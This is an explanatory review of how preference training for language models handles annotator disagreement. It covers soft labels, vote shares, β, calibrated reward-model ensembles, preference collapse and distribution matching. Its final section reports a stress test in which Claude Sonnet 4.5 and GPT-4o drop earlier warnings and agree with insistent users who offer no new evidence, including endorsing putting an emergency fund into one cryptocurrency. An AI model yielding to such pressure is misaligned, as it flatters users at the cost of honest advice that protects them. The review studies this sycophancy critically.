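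Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous votes between two answers reveal only which way people lean on average and by how much. An even vote is equally compatible with people who waver at random, two firmly opposed camps, and people who are all indifferent. They also prove that letting people declare a tie or abstain reveals the share without a preference, but still doesn't distinguish wavering from firm opposition.

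Asking the same annotators the same question twice helps separate lasting disagreement from wavering. The method compares how often two different annotators disagree with how often annotators contradict their own earlier answer. With two firm camps of equal size, the first rate is one half and the second is zero. If everyone answers at random, both rates are one half. Twice the difference between the rates gives the amount of lasting disagreement, from 0 to 1. Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on simulated votes, and the method assumes that, given a person's taste, their second answer doesn't depend on their first. If people remembered their first answer and repeated it, the method would overestimate lasting disagreement. MultiPref had a tie option but no repeated questions, so its votes can show how many annotators were indifferent but not how firm the others were.

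Asking a different question can also expose hidden groups, even with only one response from each person. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, consider a population in which half the people have exactly the opposite taste to the other half. Every comparison of two answers then splits evenly, however strong or weak the tastes are, so one comparison per person can't reveal the groups, no matter how many people respond. But the groups can be identified if each person picks a favourite from three answers.

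Suppose the necklace question also has an answer of medium length. One camp gives the long, medium and short answers scores of 2, 0 and −2, and the other camp gives them the reverse. All three possible pairs split 50–50. When people choose among all three at once, though, about 44% pick the long answer, 44% the short one and only 12% the medium one. An indifferent population would give each answer a third. (The subtitle of *TODO* also speaks of "ternary preferences", but there the term means a win, a loss or a tie between two answers.)

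The proof uses a theorem from econometrics and assumes that each person's score is a weighted sum of known features. It also assumes that the answers vary enough in those features and that people's tastes are unrelated to which prompts they see. Many varied comparisons from the same person would also work, but the number required grows with the number of features, which is very large for a language model.

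Chidambaram and colleagues simulated three personality types, two of them exact opposites, and used an algorithm that sorts people into groups and trains a separate policy for each group. When people chose between two options, the best policy for each of the opposite types matched that type's preferences 52% and 55% of the time, hardly better than chance. With three options, both figures rose to 58%, while the third type's fell from 65% to 63%. Policies trained on the true groups reached 76% and 77% for the opposite types. Three-way choices made the groups detectable, but one choice per person was still far too little data to train good policies for them.

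Knowing the groups doesn't solve the problem for methods like DPO that train a single policy directly on comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) considers a dataset in which a member of every user type labels every pair. With more than three types and Bradley-Terry preferences, any loss used for this direct training that reliably finds the best policy for the average user must ignore all pairs on which the types disagree. The alternative is to learn a separate reward model for each type, average their scores, and use the averages to relabel the data.

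## Training on vote shares, with one reward model or several

A developer who trains a separate reward model for each type of user has to know or guess who belongs to which type. It is simpler to use the vote share as the training target, which requires only several votes on each pair.

### A target of 0.6

A soft label t puts a fraction in place of the single winner. For one pair, the loss is

−t log σ(h) − (1 − t) log σ(−h)

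With t = 0.6, this loss equals the average loss over ten separate votes split six to four, so it is lowest, at 0.67, when the gap is the calibrated 0.41. At a gap of 3 the loss is 1.25, and training reduces the gap toward 0.41.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained what were in effect soft-label models when they trained reward models on every annotator's label. The only difference is that counting each vote separately gives a pair with five annotators more weight than a pair with three.

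In DPO, a soft label also lets β control how far the policy moves from the reference model. With one label per pair, β affects how fast the gap grows but not where the policy ends up. With a target of 0.6, the loss is lowest when the policy has multiplied the reference model's odds between the two answers by e^(0.41/β), so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

Unanimous votes remain a problem because a share of 1 is a hard label. Cho and colleagues found that 42% of the pairs in MultiPref were unanimous. Yet four annotators can easily agree even if a fifth of all people would choose the other answer. An old statistical correction adds one imaginary vote to each side, so four votes out of four become five out of six, and the optimal gap is 1.61 instead of infinite.

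### Where the fraction comes from

Soft labels can come from label smoothing as well as from votes. Label smoothing, a common precaution against overconfidence, lowers the target for every recorded winner by the same amount, for example from 1 to 0.9, and so treats all labels as equally doubtful. The table gives the optimal gaps.

| Training target | 6–4 vote | 9–1 vote | 10–0 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
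| Vote share | 0.41 | 2.20 | no finite value |
| Majority label, smoothed to 0.9 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Every vote, smoothed to 0.9 | 0.32 | 1.52 | 2.20 |

Smoothing the majority labels keeps the reward gap between two responses finite but, like the hinge loss, gives a narrow majority the same gap as a unanimous one. Smoothing every vote gives larger majorities larger gaps, but makes all the gaps somewhat too small.

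Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, compute the fraction from ratings. The target is σ(scale × m), where m is the difference between the two answers' ratings. In their illustration, ratings of 10 and 1 give a target of 0.95, and ratings of 10 and 7 give 0.7. The loss is lowest when the reward gap equals the scaled difference in ratings, so training shrinks wider gaps. Meta used similar information about preference strength as a margin subtracted from the reward gap, which left the loss without a finite optimum.

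The method helped most on human data. A seven-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with it on UltraFeedback scored 7.53 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.40 for DPO. When trained on SHP, a collection of replies to Reddit posts, the model scored 7.23 with the method and 6.49 with DPO, which was below the 6.84 it had scored before any preference training.

These targets are not vote shares, however. Kim and colleagues chose the scale by its accuracy on validation data, which doesn't ensure that a target of 0.7 means seven people in ten prefer that answer. On UltraFeedback, the ratings come from GPT-4, so if it gives the long answer about necklaces a 9 and the short one a 6, the target is about 0.7 no matter how people are split. On SHP, the rating is a reply's upvotes minus its downvotes, so a reply with 100 upvotes and 95 downvotes counts the same as one with five upvotes and none against.

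Computed uncertainty can differ substantially from human uncertainty. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) had 480 people relabel images of digits, with about six annotators per image. Some images came from MNIST, a standard set of real handwritten digits, and the rest were artificial blends of two digits, originally labeled by a model. The human majority disagreed with the original label on about 3% of the MNIST digits and 33% of the blends. Networks fitted the model's labels easily but didn't learn where people were unsure.

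Collecting more votes corrects some wrong labels, which helps even if training then uses only the majority. To isolate the benefit of soft labels, Pavlovic and colleagues compared them with the new majority labels. On MNIST digits that divided the annotators, their strongest network was 69.8% accurate after training on majority labels and 73.7% or 74.7% after training on soft labels, depending on how much an "unsure" counted. They consider better calibration on difficult images and more stable training to be larger benefits. Digits are an easier case than preferences, though, because the writer of a digit usually had one number in mind.

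### Vote shares against majority labels

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* compares ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models trained on vote shares with ones trained on majority labels, using four preference datasets. MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 contain human votes, while the ten "annotators" in PersonalLLM are reward models. As the theory predicts, training on vote shares produced smaller reward gaps.

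The next table shows how the one-billion-parameter models did on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the recorded choice. Lower scores are better, and a model that always predicts 0.5 scores 0.25.

| Training data | Accuracy, vote share | Accuracy, majority | Brier, vote share | Brier, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
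| MultiPref | 55.6% | 56.2% | 0.248 | 0.288 |
| HelpSteer2 | 57.3% | 57.4% | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| HelpSteer3 | 59.0% | 59.0% | 0.276 | 0.291 |
| PersonalLLM | 57.5% | 58.5% | 0.262 | 0.310 |

Training on vote shares improved the predicted probabilities on three datasets and made no difference on HelpSteer2. With eight-billion-parameter models, it again helped on MultiPref (0.234 against 0.275) but did worse than training on majority labels on HelpSteer2 (0.248 against 0.235). The probabilities were poor to begin with, and two of the four models in the table that trained on vote shares still did worse than always predicting 0.5.

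Training on vote shares can lower accuracy on clear-cut pairs. On RewardBench, the small model trained on MultiPref's vote shares ranked 44.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 58.6% when trained on majority labels. The larger model did better with vote shares, at 72.6% compared with 69.0%.

Two features of the data preparation limit what the comparison can show about contested pairs. The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each answer, which makes indifferent annotators look the same as annotators who disagreed. They also discarded every pair with a share of exactly one half, which removes the most evenly divided pairs and biases the rest. If many pairs each have a true share of 0.6 and four votes, about 35% of them split two to two. Without those, the average share among the remaining pairs is 0.65, and a model that can't tell the pairs apart learns a gap of 0.63 instead of 0.41.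 A margin of 1 raises the gap to 0.73, so the filter can widen it about two thirds as much as the margin does.

### Separating an answer's score from its spread

A soft label can represent disagreement only as a smaller gap between two answers' rewards. Mean-and-variance reward models also give each answer a spread, but people's choices alone don't determine that spread. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling* sets the scale by using two quality thresholds as anchors.

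If people's opinions of an answer follow a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s, then the shares of people who place it above a low threshold τ₁ and above a high threshold τ₂ give two equations for the two unknowns. Let z₁ and z₂ be the points at which the standard normal distribution reaches those shares. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

r = τ₁ + s z₁

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and 84% of people place an answer above the lower threshold and 16% above the higher one. Then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is −1, so the answer has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. If the shares are 69% and 31% instead, the mean is still 0 but the spread is 2. Most people consider the first answer mediocre, but they disagree more about the second.

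Preference datasets rarely contain such judgments, so the researchers generated them. They scored every answer with a Skywork reward model or a DeepSeek language model, then labeled the bottom quarter low, the top quarter high and the rest medium. Adding the Skywork labels to the training improved the Brier score on PPE-P to 0.254 for HelpSteer3 and 0.245 for PersonalLLM.

Some of that gain probably comes from imitating a better judge, since the Skywork baseline reached 66.5% accuracy on PPE-P, well above every model in the table. It is also unclear what the spread means. In a simulation where the anchor labels came from the same distribution as the votes, the method recovered both the mean and the spread. In the real experiments, each answer has only one label from one judge, so the labels can't show disagreement about that answer. A large spread may then mean only that the judge's label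 is hard to predict from the text.

How a developer uses the spread also matters. When choosing among several answers, the researchers got better results, as scored by a larger reward model, by subtracting a multiple of the spread from each answer's mean. If the spread does measure disagreement, this rule penalizes answers that some people love and others dislike.

### Using only the order of agreement

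Four votes allow only the shares 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for the leading answer, so they are crude numerical targets. The order of pairs by agreement is more reliable. A pair with a true share of 0.9 produces a unanimous vote 66% of the time, compared with 16% for a pair with a true share of 0.6. *ResponseRank* uses this order without turning agreement into a probability. During training, it ranks several pairs by how much their annotators agreed and trains the model to give wider reward gaps to pairs with more agreement. It also adds an item with a gap of zero at the bottom of each ranking, which trains the model to score the recorded winner higher in every pair.

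In a ranking of two pairs, one unanimous and one split three to one, the plain logistic loss pushes each reward gap wider with a strength of 0.5 when both gaps are zero. The ranking loss pushes the unanimous pair's gap with a strength of 0.67 and the split pair's with 0.17. But the ranking loss is lowest when both gaps are infinite and the unanimous pair's is infinitely wider. Agreement therefore determines which gap grows faster, but the ranking loss doesn't keep the split pair's gap near its calibrated value of 1.1.

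On MultiPref, ranking by agreement raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points over the Bradley-Terry model, and it matched that model's result with about 30% fewer pairs. Ranking by annotators' stated preference strength gained 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. Agreement is therefore useful even when reduced to a ranking. But the benchmark tests whether a model ranks answers correctly, so the experiment gives no reason to expect the gaps between reward scores to match the votes.

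### Several reward models that vote

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with a small ensemble of reward models whose weights add up to 1. For each pair of answers, the ensemble's predicted share is the total weight of the members that score the first answer higher. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, on every pair, this share equals the share of annotators who prefer the first answer. The approximate version, ε-pairwise calibration, requires the average squared difference between the two shares to be at most ε.

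Suppose the necklace question has a long, a medium and a short answer, and people rank them as follows.

| Share of people | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 40% | long, medium, short |
| 20% | medium, long, short |
| 40% | short, medium, long |

Sixty percent prefer long to short, 60% prefer medium to short, and 60% prefer medium to long. One reward model has one ranking, so its vote on each pair is 0 or 1. Its squared error is lowest when it matches the majority on all three pairs, which leaves an error of 0.4², or 0.16, on each. Three reward models with the rankings in the table and weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 have no error.

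The comparison ignores the size of the gap. Halpern and colleagues justify this by pointing out that when β is small, so that little holds the policy to the reference model, the policy almost always picks the higher-scoring answer, however small its lead. But a single Bradley-Terry model can predict vote shares if one calculates them from the gaps between its scores. Trained on these votes, it would predict shares of 0.57, 0.57 and 0.63, with a squared error of about 0.001. Some error remains because gaps add up. Two gaps of 0.41, from short to long and from long to medium, add up to 0.81 between short and medium, which implies a share of 69% where the true share is 60%.

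This error grows when majority preferences form a cycle. If a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A single reward model can do no better than score all three equally, for a squared error of 0.028, whereas an ensemble of the three rankings again matches the vote shares exactly. The case for an ensemble is therefore strongest when no single set of scores can explain the votes, or when the policy turns a small lead into near certainty.

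### What the theorems guarantee

For a single prompt with m possible answers and known vote shares, a perfectly calibrated ensemble with at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 members always exists. But finding one is NP-hard even in this simple case, so no algorithm can do it in a reasonable time for large problems unless P = NP.

An approximate match needs far fewer members. Suppose we pick k annotators at random and give each a reward model that reproduces that person's preferences. On a pair with vote share p, the expected squared error is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some ensemble with k members must do at least as well as this average, so about 1/(4ε) members are enough for a squared error of ε, regardless of how many people or prompts there are. Five members can reach a squared error of 0.05, and 25 can reach 0.01, which is a typical miss of ten percentage points. This proves that such an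 ensemble exists but doesn't give a practical way to build one, because nobody has a complete record of any annotator's preferences.

Another theorem deals with extreme members of the ensemble. Halpern and colleagues measure how often a member disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator. They call the member an outlier if this rate exceeds a certain multiple (at least two) of the lowest rate any reward model could achieve, plus an allowance for the ensemble's error. They prove that a developer can remove all outliers with a limited loss of calibration and without collecting more votes.

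This guarantee has no effect on divided populations. In their version of MultiPref, the majority on a pair averages 63% of the votes. The best reward model always sides with the majority and so disagrees with a random annotator 37% of the time, while the worst always sides with the minority and disagrees 63% of the time. An outlier would have to disagree more than 74% of the time, which is above that 63% maximum, so nothing would ever be removed under the theorem.

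### Training the ensemble

Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble one reward model at a time, all from the same eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

1. They train the first reward model on the vote shares, minimizing the squared difference between the share and σ(h).
2. They subtract the ensemble's predicted share from the true share on every pair. What remains is the residual.
3. They train a new reward model on the residuals.
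4. They add it to the ensemble, readjust all the weights to minimize the error, and return to step 2.

For a single pair with a vote share of 0.6, the first model ranks the majority's answer higher, so the ensemble predicts 1 and the residual is −0.4. The second model fits this negative residual best by ranking the minority's answer higher. The best weights for the two models are then 0.6 and 0.4, and the ensemble predicts exactly 0.6.

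They tested ensembles of up to eight models on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, PersonalLLM and a set of Reddit summaries, and compared their errors on new prompts with a lower limit on the error of any single ranking. That limit assumes a reward model that picks the majority's choice on every test pair. With two to four models, the ensembles had errors below this limit on all four datasets. The improvement tapered off at around six models.

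The limit is easier to beat than it sounds. If the majority's share is p, the best single ranking has a squared error of (1 − p)², and a model that always predicts 0.5 has an error of (p − 0.5)². The difference is

(1 − p)² − (p − 0.5)² = 0.75 − p

So always predicting 0.5 beats the best single ranking whenever the average majority is below 75%.

| Dataset | Average majority | Best single ranking's error minus that of always predicting 0.5 |
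|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 63% | 0.12 |
| HelpSteer2 | 74% | 0.01 |
| PersonalLLM | 76% | −0.01 |
| Reddit summaries | 84% | −0.09 |

Two reward models with opposite rankings and equal weights would predict 0.5 on every pair. They would beat the limit widely on MultiPref and narrowly on HelpSteer2 without learning which pairs people disagree on. The result on the Reddit summaries is better evidence, though that dataset has only 3,217 pairs. A fairer comparison on all four datasets would be with a single reward model trained on soft labels, treating its reward gaps as probabilities.

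The members learned different preferences. Their rankings of 100 answers to each of 50 new prompts differed noticeably, though least on the Reddit data. The examples that Halpern and colleagues selected differ mainly in length, tone and emphasis. When the prompt asked whether the Bible is based on facts, one member ranked a single sentence highest, while another preferred a short paragraph on how interpretations vary. This fits what Zhang and colleagues found about the causes of disagreement.

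The members cannot be assumed to represent real groups, because different populations can produce identical vote shares. For example, five equal groups might rank the answers long–medium–short, long–short–medium, medium–long–short, medium–short–long and short–medium–long. All three pairwise shares would be 60%, as in the earlier example, but the medium answer would be the favourite of 40% of people instead of 20%. No method that uses only pairwise shares can distinguish the two populations. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this, and the remedy is again to have people compare more than two answers at once.

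### How much five votes reveal

A vote share from a handful of people is a rough estimate. With n votes and a true share of p, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.22 for five votes and a true share of 0.6. Only 35% of five-person panels would match that share by splitting three to two. About 32% would favour the less popular answer, and 9% would be unanimous one way or the other. A developer would need 96 votes on the pair to reduce the standard error to 0.05.

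The noise does less harm in training than these figures suggest, because errors in the shares average out over pairs that the model treats alike, as single votes do. But if the model memorizes individual pairs, it learns the noise too. Panels of five drawn from the same population then produce gaps of −0.41, 0.41 or 1.39, depending on who took part.

A developer with a fixed budget for labels could therefore collect one vote on each of many pairs and still train well, provided the model doesn't see the data too often. Repeated votes are more valuable for checking the result, though sampling error still limits the check. Halpern and colleagues calculate that even a perfectly calibrated ensemble shows an average squared error of p(1 − p)/n when the true share is p and the test data contain n votes per pair. With four votes and a true share of 0.6, that is 0.06. Their method has the same minimum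 error in training, but this minimum doesn't depend on the ensemble, so minimizing the measured error is still sound.

### Whose shares, and of what

More votes reduce sampling error but don't correct for an unrepresentative set of annotators. If a system's users fall into two equal groups, and one prefers long answers 80% of the time and the other 40%, then users as a whole prefer them 60% of the time. But if three quarters of the annotators come from the first group, the measured share approaches 70% as votes accumulate, and the learned gap is 0.85 instead of 0.41. This error is larger than the one a margin of 1 would cause with a representative sample.

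Reweighting the votes would fix this if the developer knew each annotator's group and how common that group is among users. Halpern and colleagues see an advantage in needing neither identities nor groups, since people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. But without that information, the ensemble can only reproduce the preferences of the annotator pool, which for PersonalLLM contained no people.

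Training to match vote shares also reproduces the annotators' mistakes. If three annotators in ten overlook a false statement, the soft label for the correct answer is 0.7, and a calibrated ensemble gives 30% of its weight to members that score the false answer higher. Pruning wouldn't help even on a less divided dataset, because it removes members whose rankings differ from people's on many pairs. It would keep a member that matches people on most pairs but gets one kind of error wrong. Majority labels handle this case better, as long as most annotators notice the mistake.

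A developer could combine the two by checking facts first. Pairs in which one answer contains a verifiable error would get a hard label, and only the rest would be labeled with their vote shares. This fits Kazeev and Phan's view that pluralism begins only above a minimum standard. Someone would still have to decide whether an answer is false or merely one-sided, and whether a refusal is a matter of taste or of safety.

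Halpern and colleagues don't recommend calibration for every question either. On highly contested or sensitive issues, they consider a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, safer than one that mirrors the population. They also warn that too many refusals make a system less useful and that neutral wording can hide a bias. Those issues can't be identified from the votes alone, because a six-to-four split on abortion gives the same target of 0.6 as one on necklaces.

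## From reward gaps to the answers users read

A target of 0.6 fixes only the reward gap between two answers. How often users see each answer also depends on β and on how likely the reference model already was to write it.

### What β does to a narrow majority

Under the earlier formula for the best policy, a reward gap of h between two answers multiplies the reference model's odds of writing the higher-reward answer over the other by e^(h/β). The table shows this effect for the pair on which six of ten annotators prefer answer A. It assumes that the reference model writes both answers equally often and that the loss counts all ten votes. The gap is then 0.41 without a margin and 0.73 with a margin of 1.

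| β | Odds for A, no margin | Share of B | Odds for A, γ = 1 | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 40% | 2.1 to 1 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 to 1 | 31% | 4.3 to 1 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 1.7% | 1,500 to 1 | 0.07% |

A low β can erase a split in preferences without any margin. Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 takes the minority's answer from 40% of replies to less than 2%, or odds of 58 to 1 against it. Adding the margin makes that answer 26 times rarer still, but someone who asks the question once or twice won't notice the difference. At β = 1, a developer would need a margin of about 4.7 to reach the same 58-to-1 odds, and the largest that Meta tried was 3. Values of β this low are ordinary. Chen and colleagues reported their experiments with ties at β = 0.1, and Kruzhilov used values as low as 0.002.

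A larger β can also offset a margin, but only for one vote share at a time. With γ = 1 and β = 1.8, the six-to-four pair returns to 60:40, but a nine-to-one pair becomes 85:15 instead of 90:10.

Developers have a good reason not to set β to 1. The same coefficient applies to every prompt, including those where nine in ten annotators rejected an answer because it was wrong. On those prompts, a policy that matched the votes would give the wrong answer a tenth of the time.

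SimPO's reward is an average per token, so the log-odds between two answers of equal length are the reward gap times the number of tokens, divided by β. With β = 2.5 and 200 tokens, the six-to-four pair gets log-odds of about 32 without a margin and 59 with γ = 1, or odds of roughly 10^14 and 10^25 to one. The odds are this large because a small preference per token is multiplied over 200 tokens. The majority answer's tokens are on average only 1.18 times as probable as the minority's, or 1.34 times with the margin.

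These figures describe an optimum for one pair of exact texts, but a view can be worded in many ways. If every wording of a view gets the same reward, the formula with the reference model also holds for whole views, with the reference odds calculated by adding up the probabilities of each view's wordings. SimPO's extreme odds don't necessarily apply to whole views. They mean that the policy will almost never write that particular losing text, but it may still write a paraphrase unless training has also made paraphrases less likely.

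Halpern and colleagues explain in their survey that the answers sampled for comparison often include several near-copies of one another, and that adding more of them can also change the rewards a Bradley-Terry model learns, even though nobody's preferences have changed. One proposed correction gives less weight in the loss to answers that are close to many others, which requires someone to decide when two answers count as close.

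### Preference collapse with a perfect reward model

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that policy training can lose a split in preferences that the reward model has captured correctly. It starts from a finding by Santurkar and colleagues that language models often put over 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion. Others had attributed this to poor reward models or too little data. Xiao and colleagues assume a reward model that represents human preferences exactly and show that the policy still fails to match them, except when β is 1 and the reference model favours neither answer.

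The failure takes two forms. With β below 1, the policy exaggerates the majority's share, and at β = 0.1 a 70% preference becomes more than 99%. With an uneven reference model, the imbalance carries over to the policy, and it may not favour the majority. If the reference model writes the majority's answer 20% of the time, then at β = 1 a six-to-four vote raises that to only 27%. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the minority's answer practically disappears. Stopping training early reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, and replacing the KL penalty with other measures of divergence doesn't help.

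To see how uneven reference models are, they drew two answers to each prompt from small models and compared the answers' probabilities. The reference model usually favoured one answer almost completely, while the reward model's preferences were far more even. They suspect that length causes this, since every further token lowers the probability of a text. This explanation seems right, but it weakens the result. If each token had a probability of one half, a text 400 tokens longer than another would be 2^400 times less likely. The model might still write long answers most of the time, because there are so many of them. A lopsided comparison between two exact texts is therefore weak evidence that one view has disappeared from the model's answers.

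Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, so that the policy maximizes

average reward − average log π

The solution gives each answer a probability proportional to e^reward, so a reward gap of 0.41 produces a 60:40 split. They prove that no other penalty of this general kind has this property, apart from terms that don't affect the solution. Çağatan and Akgün derived SimPO's basic form from the same bonus. Besides the margin, SimPO differs from vote matching in β and the division by length, which together multiply the log-odds by 80 in the example above.

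In practice, the bonus ruined the models' text. Perplexity, which is high when a model finds text improbable, rose from about 7 to 2,344 on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and a published sample output from a larger model repeats the word "thank" dozens of times. Because almost all possible strings of tokens are nonsense, a bonus for spreading probability more widely makes nonsense more likely. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the bonus only to answers that the reference model considers likely enough, and keep the KL penalty for the rest.

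They measured success by the divergence between the policy's preferences on pairs of answers and the reward model's. The revised method lowered this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 on the smaller model. Even 1.57 is a poor match, since a policy that always gave an answer to which the reward model assigns a 21% chance would have the same divergence. They measured variety by entropy, which was lower than under standard training in all 18 settings. On Llama-2-7B at β = 1, the answers more than doubled in length. A possible reason is that the bonus applies to each acceptable wording of a view, and long answers have more wordings than short ones. The target was the reward model's preference, not a human vote, so the experiment can't show that the policy came closer to what people wanted.

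### Less variety between answers, more within them

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, dispute that the loss of variety matters much. They compared the pretrained Llama 2 with Llama 2 Chat, the version tuned to be an assistant, on 434 short questions about controversial topics and 50 requests for advice or information. Each model answered every question five times.

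On the controversial questions, the chat model's answers were much more alike than the pretrained model's. Two answers to the same question shared 36% of their distinct word stems on average, compared with 17% before tuning, but the chat model's answers were also about eleven times as long. GPT-4 sorted the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The pretrained model mostly took one side, while the chat model mostly presented both. On the advice questions, Lake and colleagues looked for information that appeared in the pretrained model's answers but not in the chat model's, and found that answers containing much of it tended to be unhelpful. They conclude that tuning replaces distributional pluralism with Overton pluralism, because one answer now contains what used to be spread across several.

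This matters for margins because Meta trained its Llama 2 reward models with one. The chat model still presented both sides, whatever the margin did to the reward gaps. The study can't show whether a version without a margin would have done so more or less often, or how much of the change came from preference training. The pretrained model also became more consistent from one attempt to the next when it was only given a few example answers in its prompt.

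Another reason for caution is that one of the questions asks whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and an answer that gives both sides of that question isn't preserving legitimate disagreement. Answers can also become more alike without becoming as thorough. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers shared 45% of their word stems at about a quarter of the length, and GPT-4 rated their depth at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for Llama 2 Chat's. The test also covers only the first reply to a neutral question. Later work has studied the two sides of this tradeoff separately: whether training can restore the variety between answers, and whether an answer stays balanced when the user pushes back.

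### Training on the distribution itself

A developer who trains the model directly on the share of people who gave each answer doesn't need reward gaps or β. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) does this with a one-billion-parameter Llama chat model and 1,506 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. One question was how high a priority the federal government should give to spending more on education. 53.8% of respondents called it a top priority, and 3.9% said it should not be done. The loss is the soft-label loss extended to several options, so it is lowest when the model's probabilities equal these shares.

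The next table gives the average distance between the model's distribution and the respondents'. The distance depends on how much probability has to move to make them match, and how far it has to move along the scale of options.

| Method | Distance |
|---|---|
| Original chat model | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| A separate temperature for each question | 0.11 |
| Trained on the shares, new questions | 0.13 |

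Temperature divides all log-odds by the same number, much as a larger β would. A single temperature achieved a little over half the improvement from training, so a good part of the original model's error was overconfidence. Changing the temperature can't correct a model that puts the options in the wrong order. Using a separate temperature for each question did slightly better than training, but choosing those temperatures requires knowing each question's survey result in advance.

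Training on one topic usually helped on others. A model trained on questions about politics, for example, came closer to the public's views on trust in institutions. If this holds for larger models, a developer wouldn't need a survey on every contested subject.

Open-ended answers were harder. Jo also used questions from the quiz show *Family Feud*, which surveys 100 people. Asked to name something people read besides books, 49 said magazines and 43 said newspapers. On new questions, training reduced the distance between the model's answers and the human ones only from 0.74 to 0.67, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. For a fifth of these questions, none of the model's 100 answers matched any listed human answer. Even a one-word answer has synonyms, unlike a multiple-choice letter, and a reply to a real request can be worded in far more ways.

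Training on shares also had side effects. The model trained on opinion surveys scored lower on a general-knowledge test in almost all of the subjects shown. The model trained on *Family Feud* scored higher on the test, but it left about a third of its short stories unfinished and wrote jokes without punchlines. Its jokes were more varied than the original model's, which were mostly of one kind.

### Choosing the answer that divides people least

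A developer can also leave the model alone and change how the system picks among several drafts. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, collect several ratings for each draft and compute

value = −(1/b) log(average of e^(−b × rating))

The constant b sets how much low ratings count. When b is small, the value is close to the average rating minus b/2 times the variance. For example, a draft that four people all rate 7 has a value of 7. A draft rated 10, 10, 5 and 5 has a higher average, 7.5, but with b = 1 its value is only 5.7, so the first draft is chosen. The variant with the best results, DARC-ε, keeps all drafts whose value is close to the highest and picks the one with the smallest spread.

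Since nobody can collect ratings for every draft, the method normally estimates the spread by rewording a draft several times and measuring how much a reward model's score changes. This worked better than the reward models tested by Zhang and colleagues would suggest. Of the 100 prompts with the highest estimated disagreement, 64 were among the 100 on which people actually disagreed most, compared with 20 expected by chance. The rank correlation between estimated and human disagreement was 0.65, but it fell to 0.41 after accounting for length and average score, which provide part of the signal.

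When several people rated the chosen answers, those picked by DARC-ε averaged 8.08, compared with 7.56 for the drafts with the highest average score. On the most disputed fifth of prompts, the averages were 8.34 and 7.62, and the typical spread between raters fell from 1.00 to 0.65. The higher average is surprising because the method is meant to give up some average quality for a smaller spread. One possible explanation is that the reward model overrates drafts whose scores change with the wording.

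This success does not preserve disagreement, though. In the earlier example of two camps with opposite tastes in necklace answers, the long, medium and short answers all have the same average score. Zou and colleagues' rule picks the medium one, the favourite of only 12%, because both camps score it alike. The rule usefully protects users from an answer they would hate, but it hides that there were two camps.

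Ordinary reward models also favour uncontroversial answers to some extent. According to Halpern and colleagues, a Bradley-Terry model with unlimited votes and an unconstrained score for each answer ranks answers by how often they would beat a randomly drawn alternative. This is the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that favours answers that few people object to. Its critics have long complained that it rewards blandness.

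### Agreeing with whoever is asking

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that disagreement now tends to disappear after a model has presented both sides of a question, when the user replies that one side is right and asks the model to confirm it. In their example, a user plans to put an entire emergency fund into one cryptocurrency. The model warns against it, the user insists without offering a new argument, and the model says that going ahead makes sense.

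They wrote 198 two-turn conversations of this kind on health, money, politics, work, personal relations and disputed facts. The user's claim was broadly correct in a third of them, contested in a third and broadly wrong in a third. In the second turn, the user always insisted or expressed displeasure and never gave new evidence. Three outside annotators coded Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies to all the conversations and GPT-4o's replies to 100 of them.

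| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Reply moves towards the user's view | 73.2% | 81.4% |
| Revisions made for a stated reason | 18.4% | 11.2% |
| Revisions made only under pressure | 49.1% | 62.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its view as one among several in 24.7% of first replies and 11.6% of second replies. This qualifies the more hopeful reading of the Llama 2 Chat results, although the two studies measured different things. Llama 2 Chat answered neutral questions, while Claude replied to users who had already stated an opinion. Both models held firm most often on questions that facts could settle, and least often on personal and professional questions, where legitimate disagreement is most common.

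The percentages come from a stress test, not a sample of ordinary use, and both models have since been superseded. Moving towards a user's position is not a fault in itself when the user's claim is correct. The annotators also had to code unclear cases as giving in to pressure. Vishwarupe and colleagues call the results a minimum for capitulation, but this rule inflates the count, so the true share may well be lower.

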